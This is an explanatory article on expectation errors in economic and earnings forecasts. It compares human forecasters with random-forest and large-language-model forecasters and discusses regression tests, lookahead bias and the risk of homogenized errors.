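# AI forecasters and expectation errors in markets: removed, inherited or shared

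## What expectation errors are and how they are measured

People who set wages, invest savings or run a central bank act on forecasts of inflation, economic growth and next year's company earnings. Economists collect such forecasts in surveys. The best-known American one is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), in which around 40 economists anonymously send predictions to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia every quarter. Its records go back to 1968. Researchers measure how far each forecast missed by subtracting it from the outcome, and they find that some misses could have been predicted from information available at the time. These predictable misses are called expectation errors.

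The two main expectation errors are overreaction, where forecasters revise their predictions more than the news justifies, and underreaction, where they revise them too little. Extrapolation, which is closely related to overreaction, means expecting recent trends to continue more than they do.

Computer models now forecast many of the same things people do. Machine-learning models infer statistical relationships from past data. Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and a user can ask one where inflation is heading. These models might be free of human errors, or they might have picked them up from the human data and writing they learned from. If many people consult the same model, or similar ones, they may all make the same error where they used to make different ones.

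### The rational benchmark

Calling a forecast predictably wrong requires a standard for a good one. The strict standard is full-information rational expectations. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko explain in a VoxEU column that it assumes people know the structure of the economy, observe every shock in real time and therefore form identical expectations. Forecasts that meet this standard still turn out wrong, because nobody foresees events such as an oil shock, but nothing known on the forecast date helps to predict the errors.

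A looser standard assumes that forecasters are rational but not that they have full information. Each forecaster makes the best use of the information she has, which is incomplete because her signals are noisy or because following every data release takes too much time. Her forecast errors still can't be predicted from her own revisions. But the consensus forecast, the average of many forecasters' predictions, can be wrong in predictable ways.

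### The error-on-revision regression

Anyone testing these standards hits an obstacle: researchers do not know what each forecaster knew. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, got round it by looking at revisions. If an economist predicted 2% inflation for the end of the year in March and 3% in June, she learned something in between, and the change of one point measures how strongly she responded, whatever the news was. With the error-on-revision regression, a researcher checks whether that change predicts the miss that follows:

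$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \epsilon$$

Here $x_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ periods ahead, $F_t x_{t+h}$ is the forecast of it made now, and $F_{t-1} x_{t+h}$ is the forecast made one period ago. The left side is the error and the bracket is the revision. The constant $\beta_0$ captures any steady optimism or pessimism, $\beta_1$ measures how revisions predict errors, and $\epsilon$ is the unpredictable remainder. If $\beta_1$ is zero, revisions do not help predict errors. If it is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the forecast after an upward revision, so the forecaster revised too little (underreaction). If it is negative, outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast, so she revised too much (overreaction).

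Suppose a series sits at its mean of 0, then jumps to 10, and half of any shock survives each period. The right forecast for the next period is 5. A forecaster who thinks 80% survives predicts 8. She expected 0 before the jump, so her revision is +8, and her error is on average 5 − 8 = −3. The revision and the error have opposite signs, which is overreaction. If the series had instead fallen to −10, she would have predicted −8 when the right forecast was −5. Her revision of −8 and average error of +3 would again have opposite signs. A forecaster who thinks only 20% survives predicts 2 after the jump to 10. Her revision is +2 and her average error is +3, so the signs match, which is underreaction.

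Both forecasters misjudge the persistence of the shock. Economists call a forecaster's implicit belief about how long a shock will last her perceived persistence. The size of the coefficient is harder to interpret than its sign. For this single jump, the first forecaster's ratio of error to revision is −3/8, or about −0.38. Over a long run of overlapping shocks, the same mistaken belief gives a slope of about −0.27, because each revision then also corrects her earlier forecast.

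### Individuals overreact and their average underreacts

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the regression to professional forecasters and other groups in US and international data and found pervasive signs of underreaction in average forecasts. They attribute this to limited information, which individual forecasters use rationally.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, then ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on averages. They used 22 series from the SPF and from Blue Chip, a survey of major financial institutions whose panelists appear by name. For the consensus they confirmed the earlier finding, with a positive coefficient in 17 of the 22 series (9 of them significant at the 5% level). For individuals the sign mostly flipped. The pooled coefficient was negative in 14 of the 22, significantly so in 8. A few of their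 SPF estimates show the range:

| Series | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP price index | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |

The first four rows have the typical pattern. Unemployment and short-term interest rates are exceptions, since individual forecasters underreact there too.

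A second example shows how forecasters can each move too far while their average forecast does not move far enough. The quantity to forecast varies around 0 with a variance of 4. Each forecaster observes it through private noise with a variance of 6, so her signal has a total variance of 10, of which 4 comes from the quantity itself. The right response is to move the forecast by 4/10 = 0.4 of the signal, but everyone moves by 0.6.

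Suppose the truth is 2, and two forecasters, Ann and Ben, observe it with noise of +3 and −3. Ann sees 5 and forecasts 3, so she has revised upwards by 3 and her forecast is 1 too high. Ben sees −1 and forecasts −0.6, so he has revised downwards and his forecast is 2.6 too low. Each went too far in the direction of a private signal. But their average forecast is 1.2, which is 0.8 too low, because their noise cancelled and left only 0.6 of the truth.

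Let $x$ be the truth and $e$ the noise, with variances of 4 and 6 over all possible draws. One forecaster's revision is $0.6x + 0.6e$ and her error is $0.4x - 0.6e$. Their covariance is 0.24 × 4 − 0.36 × 6 = −1.2 and the variance of the revision is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, so her coefficient is −1.2/3.6 = −0.33. Averaging many forecasters removes the independent noise, which leaves a revision of $0.6x$, an error of $0.4x$ and a coefficient of 0.4/0.6 = +0.67.

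If everyone had used the correct weight of 0.4, each individual's coefficient would be exactly 0 and the coefficient of the average would be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Underreaction in a consensus forecast is therefore not evidence that any individual is irrational, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko pointed out. The negative individual coefficients do show a departure from rational forecasting. Bordalo and colleagues explain them with a theory called diagnostic expectations, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely, even if those outcomes remain unlikely. They estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more than they should, as in the example, where forecasters use a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

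If all the forecasters instead see the same noise, averaging cancels none of it. Every forecast is identical, and the average has the same coefficient as each individual, −0.33. With these numbers, the average's coefficient turns negative, indicating overreaction, once common noise makes up about 44% of the noise variance. Bordalo and colleagues prove a general version of the result: when more of the forecasters' information comes from a public signal, with total precision held constant, the individual coefficient stays the same and the consensus coefficient falls. They suggest that this is why the consensus is less sluggish for long-term interest rates, where everyone watches the same market prices.

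### How solid the human pattern is

The current forecast appears on both sides of the regression with opposite signs, so any random noise in it, even a typo, moves the measured revision and the measured error in opposite directions and pushes the coefficient down. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by pairing the error at one horizon with the revision at another, and still found strongly negative individual coefficients. *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information* (Liao, 2025) models forecasters who follow a simple old rule, a weighted average of their last forecast and the newest observation, which they see with noise. The model produces underreaction in the consensus and overreaction in individuals without assuming any special psychology of news, and without the noise the two coefficients would be equal. It also reproduces extrapolation, which economists test for separately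 by regressing the consensus error on the latest value of the series. A negative slope means that forecasts rely too heavily on that value. A negative individual coefficient therefore shows that forecasts move too much but does not identify the reason.

The well-known consensus result also depends on the period and on how it is tested. Frydman and Tabor (2025), in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, split the US inflation data by period. The coefficient was about 1.1 in the 1970s, but only marginally significant, and 0.07 for the 160 quarters from 1980 to 2019, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, found that revisions are not useful for predicting average forecast errors in real time. A regression fitted to the whole historical record can find a pattern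 that nobody could have exploited at the time.

Whether forecasters underreact or overreact can also depend on the variable and the horizon. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, compared forecasts that the same stock analysts made for the same firms on the same day, from 2007 to 2025. The analysts underreacted when forecasting earnings per share and overreacted when forecasting capital expenditure, both individually and in the consensus. Ke (2024), in *Analysts' Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, reports underreaction in short-term earnings forecasts and overreaction in long-term ones. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, find in surveys from 89 countries that average expectations of economic growth, inflation and similar variables overreact more at longer horizons.

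So the sign of the human bias varies. A fair comparison between people and a model has to match the variable, the horizon and the period, and compare individuals with individuals or averages with averages. The cause of a bias also affects whether a model is likely to share it. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the analysts' caution on earnings partly to reputation, since earnings arrive quickly, everyone checks them, and an analyst who stands out is penalised. A model trained only to minimise its errors does not face that penalty, so there is little reason to expect it to share the bias unless it learns it from the analysts' own forecasts.

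### Removed, inherited or homogenized

A model has removed an expectation error if nothing known on the forecast date predicts its forecast errors. The obvious sign is a coefficient near zero on a variable where people's coefficient is not, but this can mislead in both directions. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, show that an overall tendency to revise too much can mask both over- and underreaction to particular public signals, and a zero could likewise hide errors that offset each other. Conversely, forecasters with no behavioural bias can have nonzero coefficients, as in a model in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) where they choose the best possible degree of regularization, which damps a statistical model's responses so that it does not fit noise.

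The coefficient should therefore be read alongside evidence that the model makes smaller errors than people do on dates it could not have learned about. Bianchi and colleagues built a benchmark for this comparison, an algorithm that reads hundreds of data series, uses only what was verifiably public before each survey deadline, and fixes every modelling choice in advance. Between 2013 and 2018 the median SPF forecast was 18% less accurate than the algorithm's on growth and 37% less accurate on inflation, mainly because forecasters put too much weight on their own judgement. The algorithm also missed the Great Recession about as badly as the professionals did, so removing expectation errors does not remove surprises. Language models carry the further risk of lookahead bias, which makes results look too good because the model had information from after the forecast date.

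A model has inherited an error if it makes the same error as people on the same kind of task. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-32B through a forecasting experiment first designed for human participants, and the coefficient was negative and significant at all six levels of persistence. This is consistent with inheritance, but the sign alone doesn't prove it. Language models usually add some randomness to their answers, and random noise pushes an individual coefficient below zero whatever the model learned from people. The evidence for inheritance is stronger when the bias also varies across tasks as the human bias does, and when it remains after averaging many answers from the same model.

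Forecasts have become homogenized if they grow more alike because many people rely on the same or similar models, so that errors which used to cancel now point the same way. This can happen together with either of the other outcomes, and the second worked example shows what each combination does. The last two columns give the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses:

| Weight on signal | Noise | Coefficient, each forecaster | Coefficient, average | Squared error, each forecaster | Squared error, average |
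|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (too high) | independent | −0.33 | +0.67 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 (too high) | shared | −0.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 (right) | independent | 0 | +1.5 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| 0.4 (right) | shared | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The top row resembles the human forecasters in the surveys. If they all switch to one model that repeats their bias (second row), no individual forecast gets worse, but the error of the average more than quadruples. If the model is instead unbiased (bottom row), the error of each individual forecast falls from 2.8 to 2.4, but the error of the average is still nearly four times as large as in the top row, because the forecasters no longer contribute any independent information. Both regression coefficients in the bottom row are zero, so a researcher who relied on them would find nothing wrong with the forecasts.

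(Even the third row has an oddity. Curing each person's overreaction while they keep their separate signals makes the average worse, 1.44 against 0.64, since the overreaction had been offsetting the average's timidity. Anyone who knew this could scale the average up again. With shared noise there is nothing left to recover.)

Detecting homogenization therefore requires a panel of forecasts, so that a researcher can measure how strongly errors correlate across models or users and how much averaging the forecasts still improves accuracy. That correlation has to be compared with the one among human forecasters, which is well above zero. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) documents significant correlation among the errors of SPF forecasters, some of it unavoidable because a surprise affects everyone's forecasts. According to a Chicago Fed article, households, professional forecasters and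 Federal Reserve policymakers all made large errors on inflation between 2020 and 2024, on average about three times as large as before. Such common errors can arise without a shared model, so researchers need to measure how far the correlation among today's models exceeds this human baseline.

### Why expectations move prices

A share is worth what its future payments are worth today, so its price depends on what buyers expect those payments to be. In the simplest valuation formula, the price equals next year's payment divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. With a payment of $5, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 3%, the price is 5/0.05 = $100. If investors expect 4% growth instead, the price is 5/0.04 = $125. In this example, overestimating growth by one percentage point raises the price by 25%, and the price falls back when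 the extra growth fails to appear.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, find that good news makes investors too optimistic about the long-term earnings growth of companies in the S&P 500, the index of large US companies. Share prices then rise too far, and low returns follow as investors are disappointed. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025), in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, conclude from surveys linked to trading records that individual investors act on their beliefs, but often change their portfolios only modestly. They also find that differences between investors' views are far larger than changes in the average view over time, and that the same people tend to stay optimistic or pessimistic for years.

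That disagreement lets optimists buy from pessimists, and the price then roughly follows the average forecast, weighted by the money behind each one. With Ann and Ben's numbers, a market of people with independent signals would price an asset worth 2 at about 1.2, and the price would rise gradually as the truth came out. If everyone had Ann's signal, the price would go to 3 and then fall. How much a shared model could distort prices this way in a real market depends on how much money is traded on its forecasts.

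## Machine-learning forecasts of company earnings against analysts

Analysts at banks and brokerage firms publish forecasts of each company's earnings per share for the coming quarters and years. These forecasts allow a good test of whether statistical learning removes human error, because companies later report the actual figures. With thousands of firms reporting, a model also has far more cases to learn from than it would with a few series on inflation or growth.

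Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, made a strong claim that machines forecast earnings better than analysts. They trained a model whose forecasts were almost exactly right on average, and reported that trading against the analysts' errors earned 1.54% a month. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, published in the same journal, attribute the profit to lookahead bias.

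### How a random forest corrects an analyst

The 2023 model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups through a series of splits, and its prediction for a new case is the average outcome of that case's group. In an example from the paper, the first split separates firms by their past earnings per share. The 57% of cases below the cutoff later earned $0.06 a share on average, and the 43% above it earned $0.73. The next round splits the weaker group again by past earnings and the stronger group by share price. At each step the algorithm tries variables and cutoffs and keeps the split that reduces the squared error most.

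A single decision tree with many splits fits chance patterns in its data. Van Binsbergen and colleagues therefore grew 2,000 trees, each at most seven splits deep and trained on a random 1% of the cases, and considered only a random subset of the variables at each split. Because the trees make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts cancels many of them.

The inputs were company data (the last reported earnings, share prices and returns, and 67 financial ratios), four macroeconomic series as they stood at the time, and the analysts' own forecasts. Each month from 1986 to 2019, the random forest trained on the most recent year of data, or two years for the longest horizon, and predicted earnings at five horizons from one quarter to two years.

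The analysts' own forecasts were the random forest's most useful input, ahead of past earnings and the share price. Analysts know things that aren't in the accounting data, so leaving out their forecasts would lose information. But if firms with a $2.00 forecast have recently reported $1.80 on average, the model will predict something near $1.80 for the next such firm.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues then subtract the random forest's forecast from the analysts', divide the difference by the share price and call the result the analysts' bias. If the analysts forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, the forest forecasts $1.80 and the share price is $40, the bias is 0.5%. This measure is available on the day of the forecast, so an investor could trade on it, whereas comparing forecasts with reported earnings means waiting for the report. It measures bias only if the forest's forecast is the best anyone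 could have made with that day's information.

### Optimism that grows with the horizon

The analysts were too optimistic at every horizon. The table gives averages in dollars per share, with squared errors in the last two columns:

| Horizon | Actual earnings | Analysts minus actual | Forest minus actual | Squared error, analysts | Squared error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.291 | +0.028 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
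| Two quarters | 0.323 | +0.053 | −0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | 0.341 | +0.072 | +0.002 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | 1.167 | +0.154 | +0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | 1.387 | +0.384 | −0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

Analysts' optimism about quarterly earnings rises from about 10% of actual earnings one quarter ahead to 21% three quarters ahead. For annual earnings it rises from 13% to 28%. The random forest's average error is statistically indistinguishable from zero at all five horizons.

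The forest improves accuracy much less than it reduces average bias. Its mean squared error is only 2% to 8% below the analysts', because most of the error in an individual forecast comes from news that neither the analysts nor the forest could foresee. For annual earnings, subtracting the analysts' average optimism from every forecast would have done about as well. At two years, lowering each forecast by the average of $0.384 cuts the mean squared error by 0.384², or 0.147, to 1.862, compared with 1.897 for the forest. At one year, the same method gives 0.662, compared with 0.670 for the forest. The comparison is unfair to the forest, because nobody could have known the exact size of the correction in advance, but it suggests that the main problem with analysts' annual forecasts was a general tendency to be too high. At the quarterly horizons, a flat correction achieves much less than the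 forest did.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on why analysts are optimistic, but they cite work by Anna Scherbina suggesting that analysts hold back negative information. She found that disappointing earnings tend to follow when more analysts stop revising their forecasts for a company. A model trained on reported earnings would not withhold bad news in this way.

### Trading against the bias

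If investors believe analysts, stocks with overly optimistic forecasts should be overpriced and have low returns later. Van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted stocks into five groups each month by the measured bias in analysts' forecasts. The group with the least optimistic forecasts returned an average of 1.32% a month, while the group with the most optimistic forecasts lost 0.14%. Buying the first group and short-selling the second (borrowing shares to sell and buying them back later) earned the difference, 1.46% a month.

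Part of any such return may be a reward for taking known risks, and economists call what remains after subtracting that part alpha. Against a standard model with five risk factors, the alpha was 1.54% a month, which compounds to about 20% a year. The profits came mostly in the first months after sorting. Oddly, the bias in two-year forecasts significantly predicted returns, but the bias in one-year forecasts did not.

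The 2023 study also found that companies issued more shares when analysts' forecasts were more optimistic than the forest's, sometimes up to two years before the earnings came out. The proposed explanation is that managers have private information, recognise the optimism and issue shares while the price is high.

### The lookahead dispute

All of this depends on the forest using no information from after the forecast date. Suppose analysts forecast $2.00 for a company that will report $1.60, and the best forecast with today's information is $1.90. The analysts' bias is then $0.10. If later information leaks into the forest and it predicts $1.80, the measured bias doubles to $0.20. The extra $0.10 comes from bad news that is not yet public, so a strategy that sells the stock on this signal will profit when the news comes out.

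Van Binsbergen and colleagues replaced the random forest's forecast with the earnings that companies went on to report, and the resulting returns were many times larger. They offered this check as context for their own result, which looked large by usual standards. But it also means that if a small fraction of that future information had leaked into the forecast, it could have produced an alpha of the size they found.

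Zhang and colleagues conclude that this happened. Once they removed the lookahead bias, the alpha disappeared, and neither other machine-learning models nor combinations of models restored it. Linear models, which predict earnings with a weighted sum of the inputs, were as accurate as the machine-learning models, and trading on their forecasts was more profitable. By contrast, the 2023 study had found that linear models were less accurate than analysts and that most of the trading profits from an earlier linear model disappeared after the 2000s.

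Van Binsbergen and colleagues had written that their forecasts were out-of-sample by design and used only information available at the time. With a rolling training window this is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Suppose a model makes a forecast in June 2005 after training on the previous twelve months. An analyst's forecast from April 2005 for the whole of 2005 falls inside that window, but the company will not report the year's earnings until early 2006. A researcher working years later has a database that already pairs the forecast with its result. Unless she excludes the pair, the model trains on a number that nobody had in June 2005. The safe rule is to admit a past forecast only once the company has reported. (This example shows a general hazard of the design. It is not a reconstruction of the particular fault that Zhang and colleagues diagnosed.)

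The dispute does not affect the finding that analysts are optimistic on average, because that finding comes from comparing their forecasts with reported earnings and does not use the forest. The firm-by-firm measure of bias does use the forest, so a leak would call into question both that measure and the result on share issues, which uses the same measure. The 2% to 8% gain in accuracy is, if anything, probably too high for this model.

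Analysts may still be biased even though the alpha disappeared. Investors may know that analysts are optimistic and discount their forecasts, in which case nobody can make money from the bias.

### Hindsight in other financial models

Lookahead bias has affected other machine-learning results in finance. *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, by the investment writer Swedroe, describes a 2023 study whose algorithms picked mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. Researchers who replicated the study traced the result to a coding error that gave the algorithms future information. In *Corrigendum*, Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) revised their own work on predicting bond returns after finding that they had used information not available on the forecast date. The predictability shrank but remained statistically and economically significant. (This Bianchi is not the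 co-author of Ludvigson and Ma.)

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of variables, even when every number carries the right date. Researchers often train return-forecasting models on variables that academic papers have already shown to predict returns, but an investor in 1990 could not have read a paper from 2008. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, measured how much this matters for share returns. They built over 18,000 signals mechanically from financial statements, so that later discoveries could not influence the list, and used the algorithm to select the useful ones.

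Between 1987 and 2019, their real-time strategy earned 0.95% a month when it weighted all stocks equally and 0.40% when it weighted them by company size. The same kind of algorithm earned more than 3.5% a month with equal weights when its inputs were published predictors, so a weaker algorithm doesn't explain the lower return. Trading costs reduced the two real-time figures to 0.73% and 0.25%. These results concern returns, not earnings, but van Binsbergen and colleagues had made the same objection to older linear earnings models, which used variables already known to work.

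Researchers can guard against look-ahead bias by limiting the machine to information available by the date of the analyst's forecast. Ye does this in a comparison of analysts and machines across 47 markets, producing a machine forecast each time an analyst issues one. Language models pose a further problem because they may have memorized the outcomes from their training text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to measure this effect.

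### Machine learning as a benchmark for human bias

Van Binsbergen and colleagues used their random forest as a stand-in for a rational forecaster. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma did the same for macroeconomic surveys, with stricter precautions against hindsight. Their algorithm also beat the human forecasters by a wider margin, 18% on growth and 37% on inflation, compared with a few percent for the forest on earnings.

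The macroeconomic comparison covers two national series and the earnings comparison covers thousands of firms, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a difference in this direction is plausible. An algorithm can weigh all of the hundreds of public data series that bear on US inflation, while an analyst who follows a dozen companies may know things about them that no public series contains.

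*Behavioral Machine Learning?* applies the error-on-revision regression to earnings forecasts from three machine-learning methods, including random forests, and finds that their revisions also predict their errors, often in ways similar to human analysts. For this pattern, the result casts doubt on calling the gap between person and machine a human bias, which assumes that a good machine would not show it. According to the study, regularization can make the algorithms look sluggish, while measurement noise in their data makes their revisions look excessive. The noise matters more at longer horizons, so the coefficient can be positive for near-term earnings and negative for distant ones.

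Ke found the same pattern among human analysts. Algorithms with no psychology can produce it, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that analysts are irrational. This objection doesn't apply to analysts' steady optimism, which appears in the regression's constant, not its slope. Damping a model's responses gives it no general reason to forecast too high, so optimism is the clearest human error in earnings forecasts.

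### Which errors a machine can correct

Researchers on the two sides of the argument had been testing different models. Zhongjin Lu, John Campbell, Harrison Ham and Katherine Wood set out to measure how much the choice of model mattered. In *Expectations Matter*, published in *Management Science*, they varied the modelling choices systematically and found that 80% of the resulting machine forecasts failed to beat the analysts. Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?*, an account from Lu and Campbell's university, puts the number of combinations at 3,024 and the computing time at about five years. It names three choices that decided how accurate a model was:

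- **Correcting instead of forecasting.** The successful models started from an existing analyst forecast and predicted how far off it would be. Models that had to produce an earnings figure from scratch did worse than the analysts.
- **Mean absolute error.** This is the penalty the model tries to minimise in training. Suppose three forecasts miss by $0.10 each and one misses by $3.00 because the company collapsed. If the model minimises squared errors, the collapse counts 300 times as much as the other three misses together. With absolute errors it counts 10 times as much, so a few disasters have less influence on the forecasts for ordinary firms.
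- **Time-series cross-validation.** The researcher chooses the model's settings by testing them on data from after the training period, as a real forecaster would have to.

The study reports that the best choices stayed the same over time, which makes it less likely that the best of its 3,024 models was just lucky. The biases that the most accurate model corrected relate mostly to the analysts' previous errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price. Some of these relationships are linear and some are not, which partly conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that linear models do just as well.

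The two studies agree more closely on trading profits. *Expectations Matter* finds that share prices already correct for most of the predictable bias in analysts' forecasts, though the rest can take up to nine months to disappear. An investor who corrects the forecasts therefore gains mostly information that prices already reflect. Zhang and colleagues found no profits to be made from machine learning.

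The accuracy gain is larger for small companies. Lu calls it modest for large firms and says some people might even call it small. Around 20 analysts may follow a company like Starbucks, and each can check a forecast against the others'. A small company may have only one analyst, whose biases nobody else corrects, and there the gain is substantial. The gain has narrowed in recent years, but less so for small companies. Li and colleagues also found that their trading strategies worked mainly among small stocks, where large investors have less room to trade.

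Human analysts keep an advantage where the relevant knowledge is hard to put into data. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) describes an AI analyst that beat most human analysts at predicting share returns, especially when information was plentiful and transparent. Humans did better on companies in financial distress and on those with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Combining the human and AI forecasts substantially reduced extreme errors. After new kinds of data became available, analysts whose employers had invested in AI caught up with the machine.

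## Language models as forecasters of inflation and growth

The earnings models learned a single task from numerical data. A large language model learns from decades of human commentary on inflation, recessions and interest rates, so it is more likely than a random forest to inherit people's errors. Lookahead bias is also harder to rule out, because the text includes the outcomes. If a researcher in 2024 asks a model to forecast inflation for 2015, the 2015 figures may have been in its training data, so an accurate answer may reflect memory rather than forecasting skill.

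### Forecasts from newspaper headlines

Bybee (2023), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, drew 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles at random from each month between 1984 and 2021. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each headline and asked whether the news would increase or decrease a particular variable, such as real GDP or the consumer price index (CPI), the best-known measure of US inflation. The model answered "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain" and added an explanation of under 25 words.

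One headline from June 1989 reported a deal that opened Japan's mobile phone market to American companies. GPT-3.5 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise because US phone companies could grow, that unemployment would fall because they would hire, and that consumer prices would fall because competition would increase.

Bybee combined the answers for each month or quarter into one number:

$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{increases} - \text{decreases}}{\text{increases} + \text{decreases}}$$

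If the model answers "increase" to 60 headlines and "decrease" to 40, the balance is 0.2. The balance excludes "uncertain" answers, which were the majority for every variable. For the CPI they made up 86%, so a quarter's balance uses only roughly 130 of its 900 headlines.

The balance has no unit, so researchers can't compare it directly with a forecast of 2.5% inflation. They can only check whether it rises and falls with the surveys. Its average level is also hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 answered "decrease" for the S&P 500 almost twice as often as "increase" (27% against 15%), over four decades in which the index rose many times over. Headlines may be mostly bad news, or the model may lean toward pessimistic answers regardless of the news. To find out, Chaudhry (2025), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a discussion of Bybee's paper of the same title, suggests giving the model irrelevant headlines,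 such as celebrity gossip, and making it choose between up and down. If it answers "up" 60% of the time, that is its baseline without relevant news.

### What GPT-3.5 shared with people

Bybee compared the balance with the SPF on 13 macroeconomic series. Across all series, it had almost no correlation with the level of the professionals' forecasts (0.07) but a higher one with their revisions (0.26). That makes sense, because headlines carry news and forecasters revise in response to news. The correlation with revisions was 0.42 for the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, 0.34 for the CPI and 0.33 for GDP growth. The two government spending series had no reliable positive correlation.

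Bybee then looked for the underreaction that economists find in consensus forecasts. He ran the error-on-revision regression on the 11 series other than government spending, replacing the SPF's revision with GPT-3.5's balance. The pooled correlation was +0.14 and statistically significant, compared with an insignificant +0.12 using the SPF's own revisions. Bybee concludes that GPT-3.5 can match the observed underreaction.

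But the errors in this regression are the SPF's, not the model's. Suppose a quarter's headlines point to higher prices, the professionals raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 2.5%, and inflation comes in at 3%. The balance is high and the professionals' error is +0.5 points. Quarters like this produce a positive link in the regression, which shows that the professionals revised their forecasts too little in response to news the model picked up. The regression can't show how far GPT-3.5 would have revised a forecast, because the balance is not an inflation forecast and so has no error.

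GPT-3.5's knowledge of later events could also produce this result. If it answered "increase" because its training text described the inflation that followed, its answers would predict the professionals' forecast errors very well. Bybee argues that such knowledge would push the model's expectations towards rationality and so work against his findings, but in this regression it would work in his favour.

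His argument does hold for share returns, where the case for inheritance is stronger. Bybee compared GPT-3.5's balance for the S&P 500 with a survey of individual investors and a survey of chief financial officers, and found an average correlation of 0.47. Human surveys of this kind have an average correlation of 0.43 with one another. GPT-3.5 was more optimistic after a year of high returns, with a correlation of 0.32 in the months that the investor survey covers, compared with 0.17 for the investors. Over the shorter life of the CFO survey, neither the model nor the CFOs showed a clear link. The model's optimism also tended to come before low returns, as investors' optimism does. A model that remembered the market's path would have been optimistic before high returns, so memory can't explain the pattern.

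It is less clear what the model extrapolates. After a good year for shares, newspapers usually report good profits too, and either could make the model's answers more optimistic. To separate the two effects, Chaudhry proposes invented headlines that combine high past returns with weak cash flows, and the reverse. This experiment would be hard to run on human investors.

Bybee also tested the model on articles published after its training data ended in September 2021. This sample ran to March 2023 and covered 79 weekly readings of the investor survey and five quarters of the SPF. The model's answers correlated with the surveys about as well as before, if anything better, so GPT-3.5 did not need to have seen the outcomes to agree with the people surveyed. Bybee did not repeat the regression on the SPF's errors for this period, and five quarters during one inflation surge would be too few for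 it.

If a language model reproduces human errors, its answers can substitute for surveys that nobody conducted. Bybee trained a simple regression to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers from the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and used it with *New York Times* articles to extend the series back to 1900. He removed what a statistical forecaster could have predicted from economic data and called the common part of the remainder "sentiment". High sentiment came before low market returns, and among industries whose share prices had soared, those that moved more closely with sentiment were more likely to crash. One common factor explains 85% of the variation in the generated expectations, which suggests that the answers mostly reflect whether the news is good or bad overall and contain little specific to inflation or housing.

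In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Bank of England researchers Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) study mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the same model. They ask whether it can use information about prices to form perceptions of current inflation as well as expectations of future inflation.

### Simulating the professional forecasters

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used a language model to simulate individual panellists' numerical forecasts. The survey is anonymous, but the Philadelphia Fed thanks most of the panellists by name. The researchers looked these people up and recorded their education, job, employer, likely country of origin and use of social media. They then told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as each person on the date of each survey from 1999 to 2023. They gave it the economic data available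 at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys, and told it to ignore any later information.

Their argument for why this might beat the humans starts from two kinds of information. Public data, $x$, are open to everyone. Other knowledge, $z$, such as experience, intuition and private insight, is available only to people. The outcome is

$$y = f(x, z) + \epsilon$$

and forecaster $i$ predicts $f(x, z) + \Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ contains her bias and noise. An ordinary algorithm has no $\Delta_i$ but also no $z$. A language model that receives the last survey's median gets some of $z$ indirectly, because the panellists used it to make their forecasts. Hansen and colleagues argue that the model extracts this information and leaves out the bias.

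The equations do not guarantee that, so the claim depends on the results. The median contains the panel's typical bias as well as its knowledge, and a model that repeated the median would inherit both.

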